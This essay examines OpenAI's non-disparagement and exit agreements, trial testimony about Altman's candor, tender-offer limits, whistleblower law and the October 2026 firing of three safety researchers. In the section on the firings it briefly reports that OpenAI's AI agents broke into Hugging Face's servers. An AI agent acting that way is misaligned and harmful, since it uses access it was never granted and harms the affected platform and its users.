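The 2026 trial produced far harsher criticism, most of it about Altman's leadership. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Ilya Sutskever had spent about a year collecting the evidence behind his memo on Altman and had written it up at the board's request. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board acted in November 2023 and, Reuters added, had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

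Sutskever had a serious criticism that the public did not hear from him, but the exit agreement cannot explain most of his silence. He wrote the memos while he was a board member and an employee, and for six months after the failed firing he had no exit papers to sign. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed a letter during that crisis calling for Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. When he left, he expressed confidence in the company, which a non-disparagement clause doesn't require. The mutual non-disparagement promise he made then may have kept him quiet from May 2024 until the court called him.

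Murati testified that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Helen Toner said no single cause led to the firing, and cited both Altman's resistance to the board's oversight and his lack of candor. Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

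Complaints like these bear on safety because the board was supposed to restrain the company if it became reckless, and it could not do so if its chief executive misled it. But they are mainly about his honesty, and most concern events in boardrooms and private conversations. Ordinary confidentiality duties would have discouraged the witnesses from describing those events in public even if OpenAI had never asked anyone for a non-disparagement promise.

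Rosie Campbell gave the most direct evidence about safety. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, which worked on its readiness for AGI. The Mendocino Voice counted her among three witnesses who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she described a shift from research toward products and said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board evaluated it.

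This appears to be the incident that Kokotajlo had raised two years earlier and Microsoft had denied. Campbell's testimony makes his complaint look much stronger than it did in June 2024, when it was easy to dismiss as office rumor. The incident was also inside information, so her confidentiality agreement would have covered it whether or not she had signed anything when she left.

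## What the release changed for former staff

In the week after Piper's first report, OpenAI promised never to cancel vested units, to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." For most former staff, this ended the arrangement that Vox had exposed. But OpenAI made these promises by email and press statement, and the exception for mutual clauses applied to some of the people who knew most about the company. OpenAI also said nothing at first about loosening its control over tender offers, and it kept the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join.

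### What the messages said

OpenAI sent different wording to different people. It told those who had left with equity that, whether or not they had signed the agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units," and that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement." A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quoted a narrower email, in which the company "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision." A non-solicitation provision is a promise not to recruit the company's staff. OpenAI told Beth Barnes informally that it would release her from both provisions in the general release, and that it did not intend to enforce them in anything else she had signed.

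The broader message covered the whole agreement, including the clause that kept it secret. It was weaker, though, because it only stated an intention, which OpenAI could change, especially under new management or during a dispute. The narrower message actually gave up some of OpenAI's rights, but it left the secrecy clause in place, so Jeremy Schlatter felt he had to ask permission before mentioning his own release.

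Barnes also pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. An email from the personnel department doesn't meet that standard. Zvi argued that former staff had given nothing in return for the release, so it might not bind OpenAI.

Under section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release can extinguish an obligation even if the person released gives nothing new in exchange. The rule about two signatures may not matter either, because a company that gives up its own right is not rewriting the contract. The phrase "does not intend to enforce" is harder to read as a release. Still, a former employee who criticized OpenAI because of that email could argue that the company had invited her to rely on it. Altman strengthened that argument on August 1, 2024, when he wrote that in May "we voided non-disparagement terms for current and former employees."

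A former employee would probably win if OpenAI sued, but she would have to pay for a lawyer first, and the release she signed made her liable for OpenAI's legal fees if she lost. OpenAI could have removed nearly all of this doubt by sending everyone a signed one-page amendment to countersign.

### Who received them

Outsiders could not reliably find out who was still under the agreement by asking former staff, because the secrecy clause might still bind anyone OpenAI had not released. Some readers of the LessWrong post suspected that OpenAI had released ordinary staff but quietly left out the prominent safety researchers.

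Piper said in the discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had not released former staff selectively. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company pick them out. Many others confirmed their release to her afterward. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, and she thought anyone left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. She also saw little for OpenAI to gain from a selective release, which would have been hard to hide and very unpopular if it came out.

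Piper's first six contacts are a small sample. If OpenAI had withheld the release from a random 30 percent of signers, the chance that all six had received it would be about 12 percent. If it had withheld it from 10 percent, the chance would be 53 percent. The six releases are therefore evidence that OpenAI did not exclude a large share of signers, but they are weak evidence about a small share, for which the lack of anonymous complaints is better evidence. One skeptic in the discussion accepted that most rank-and-file staff would have no reason to announce their release, but was still surprised that people in policy and evaluation jobs had not done so. Hilton said this was because some were still deciding what to say, some worried about the remaining legal ambiguity, and most did not want to be publicly associated with a controversy.

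According to Piper, OpenAI did not reliably email people who had left before 2019, but it released those who wrote to its HR department. Anyone who had forgotten the clause or missed the news would not have known to write.

The exception for mutual agreements was small. Piper said that it included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, while Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered only those who had left to start Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. It was important because senior people are the most likely to have seen how OpenAI's leaders behaved, and the public had no list of who was still bound. There is a reasonable case for treating people with mutual agreements differently, because they had presumably negotiated their terms and received a promise in return, and releasing them unilaterally would have left OpenAI bound not to disparage them. But OpenAI could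 have offered to cancel both promises.

### Access to share sales

OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price as everyone else. In June 2024, CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million each but had limited former employees to $2 million. A former employee with $6 million in vested units could therefore sell only a third of them, while a current employee with the same holding could sell them all, even though the price was the same for both.

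Later that month CNBC reported that OpenAI had reversed this policy and would let current and former employees take part in its annual sales on equal terms. This did more for many former staff than the promise about clawbacks, because it let them turn their equity into cash. OpenAI appears to have kept to the new policy. Former employees were eligible for the SoftBank purchase at the end of 2024 and for a sale in October 2025 in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock.

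The change was only a policy, and the holding-company agreement still gave OpenAI the power to decide who could sell equity. In July 2024, five senators asked whether the company would give up its ability to keep critics out of tender offers. OpenAI did not answer the question directly in its reply.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and replaced former employees' profit participation units with ordinary stock. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether any clause replaced section 7.5(c) of the old agreement, which had made vested units conditional on a release.

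A stock market listing would remove most of this remaining leverage. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described OpenAI as preparing for an expected public offering. Shareholders in a listed company can sell to anyone, though insiders and early holders usually must wait some months. Until then, a former employee who wants to sell still needs OpenAI's cooperation.

### Could OpenAI have enforced the clause?

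Barnes wrote that she understood from more recent legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if a court were asked to read the non-disparagement clause strictly. Several bodies of law support that advice, but each covers only part of the problem.

In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered laid-off workers severance agreements with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, held that merely offering such terms was unlawful because they discouraged workers from using their rights. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 but declined to endorse the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel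 withdrew the guidance that had told employers how broadly to read the ruling.

Even at its strongest, the decision would have helped only some OpenAI staff. Federal labor law excludes managers and supervisors, and it protects talk about pay and working conditions much more clearly than warnings that the company's models might endanger the public. OpenAI's release also expressly preserved signers' rights under that law.

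Since 2022, a California statute has barred employers from using exit agreements to prevent people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. It has also required employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may reflect this rule, since seven calendar days normally include five working days. But the statute doesn't protect people who speak about serious risks an AI company takes without breaking the law.

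The threat to vested equity was more open to legal challenge than the promise of silence. Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to make people sign a release to receive wages they are owed, and voids any such release. It is unclear whether OpenAI's units counted as wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a bank keep an employee's restricted stock because he had resigned before it vested and so had not earned it. That reasoning suggests that stock already vested has been earned. OpenAI could have replied that its units had always depended on a release, so nobody fully earned them before signing one. A court might have accepted that argument for an ordinary waiver of claims, but it seems unlikely to have accepted it for a lifelong ban on criticism that the holding-company agreement never mentioned.

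A former employee could also have argued that she signed under duress, or that the terms were too one-sided to enforce. No court considered any of these arguments, because OpenAI never sued anyone under the clause. The clause could still keep former staff quiet, as long as those with millions of dollars at stake did not want to risk losing in court.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

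The rule OpenAI was most plausibly breaking is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment fraud. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

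In July 2024, The Washington Post published a letter in which OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company. They alleged that its agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

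The exit papers that Vox published allowed signers to file charges with government agencies and cooperate with investigations, so the allegation about prior consent presumably concerned other documents, perhaps older exit papers or the agreements people signed when they joined. A waiver of rewards would be a problem even in papers that allowed reporting, as it was for Monolith, because the rewards are the main incentive to report. The SEC announced no enforcement action over the agreements in the year after the complaint.

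The complaint had more effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had passed the letter to the Post, wrote to Altman asking for the agreements and for details of how OpenAI had changed them. The five senators who asked about tender offers, led by Brian Schatz, also asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon answered for OpenAI by repeating its May promises, including the exception for mutual agreements. His reply put those promises on record with Congress but did not extend them.

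### What whistleblower law now covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to protect staff who report dangers at the largest AI developers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

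The law applies to contracts as well as firings, so a developer could not use a non-disparagement clause to block one of these reports. But it does not mention criticism in general. It protects an employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not one who publishes the same facts on a blog. Because the law refers to employees, it is unclear whether it protects people who have already left.

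The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, lets them report security weaknesses and dangers to the public even where no law has been broken, and bars companies from using contracts to waive these rights. It too protects reports to the government, to Congress and within the company. Neither measure would have protected the freedom to criticize OpenAI to anyone, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away.

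Kokotajlo still could not say everything either, The Decoder noted, because he had signed confidentiality agreements when he was hired. For critics who relied on public information, the May 2024 release was enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that in April 2025 a group of former employees joined outside experts in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. Signing such a letter would have been a serious risk for anyone bound by the old non-disparagement clause.

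### The dismissals of October 2026

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed what OpenAI could still do without a non-disparagement clause. On October 1, news broke that the company had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

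Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate an incident that July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, the testing organization where Barnes had worked, to examine what happened, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He said that OpenAI told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the reasons given for the firings a pretext.

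Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not.

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such information, even from a friendly outsider. But OpenAI had also asked Korbak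 to explain its systems to METR, and if it never told him where the limits were, he could easily have crossed one while doing his job.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter in which they defended their conduct and warned that abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture" at the company. None of the news accounts reports whether OpenAI offered them exit terms, or what those terms were. About a week after OpenAI dismissed them, all three were publicly accusing it of bad faith. Under the exit papers OpenAI used in early 2024, they would have had to give up the right to criticize the company or risk losing their vested equity.

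Former staff still could not speak freely about everything. Korbak might have had to publish what he told METR to show that none of it was improper, but his duty of confidentiality would probably have prevented that. OpenAI, which decides what counts as confidential, could release whatever it chose.

The law offered them little help. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private organizations or the press. According to Nolan, Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, but added that this did not make the firings right. There is a case for his view, since a company could hardly keep any secrets if each employee could decide which outsiders to tell. But without that protection,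 safety staff who work with outside evaluators depend on their employer's permission, and may learn that they have exceeded it only when they are fired.
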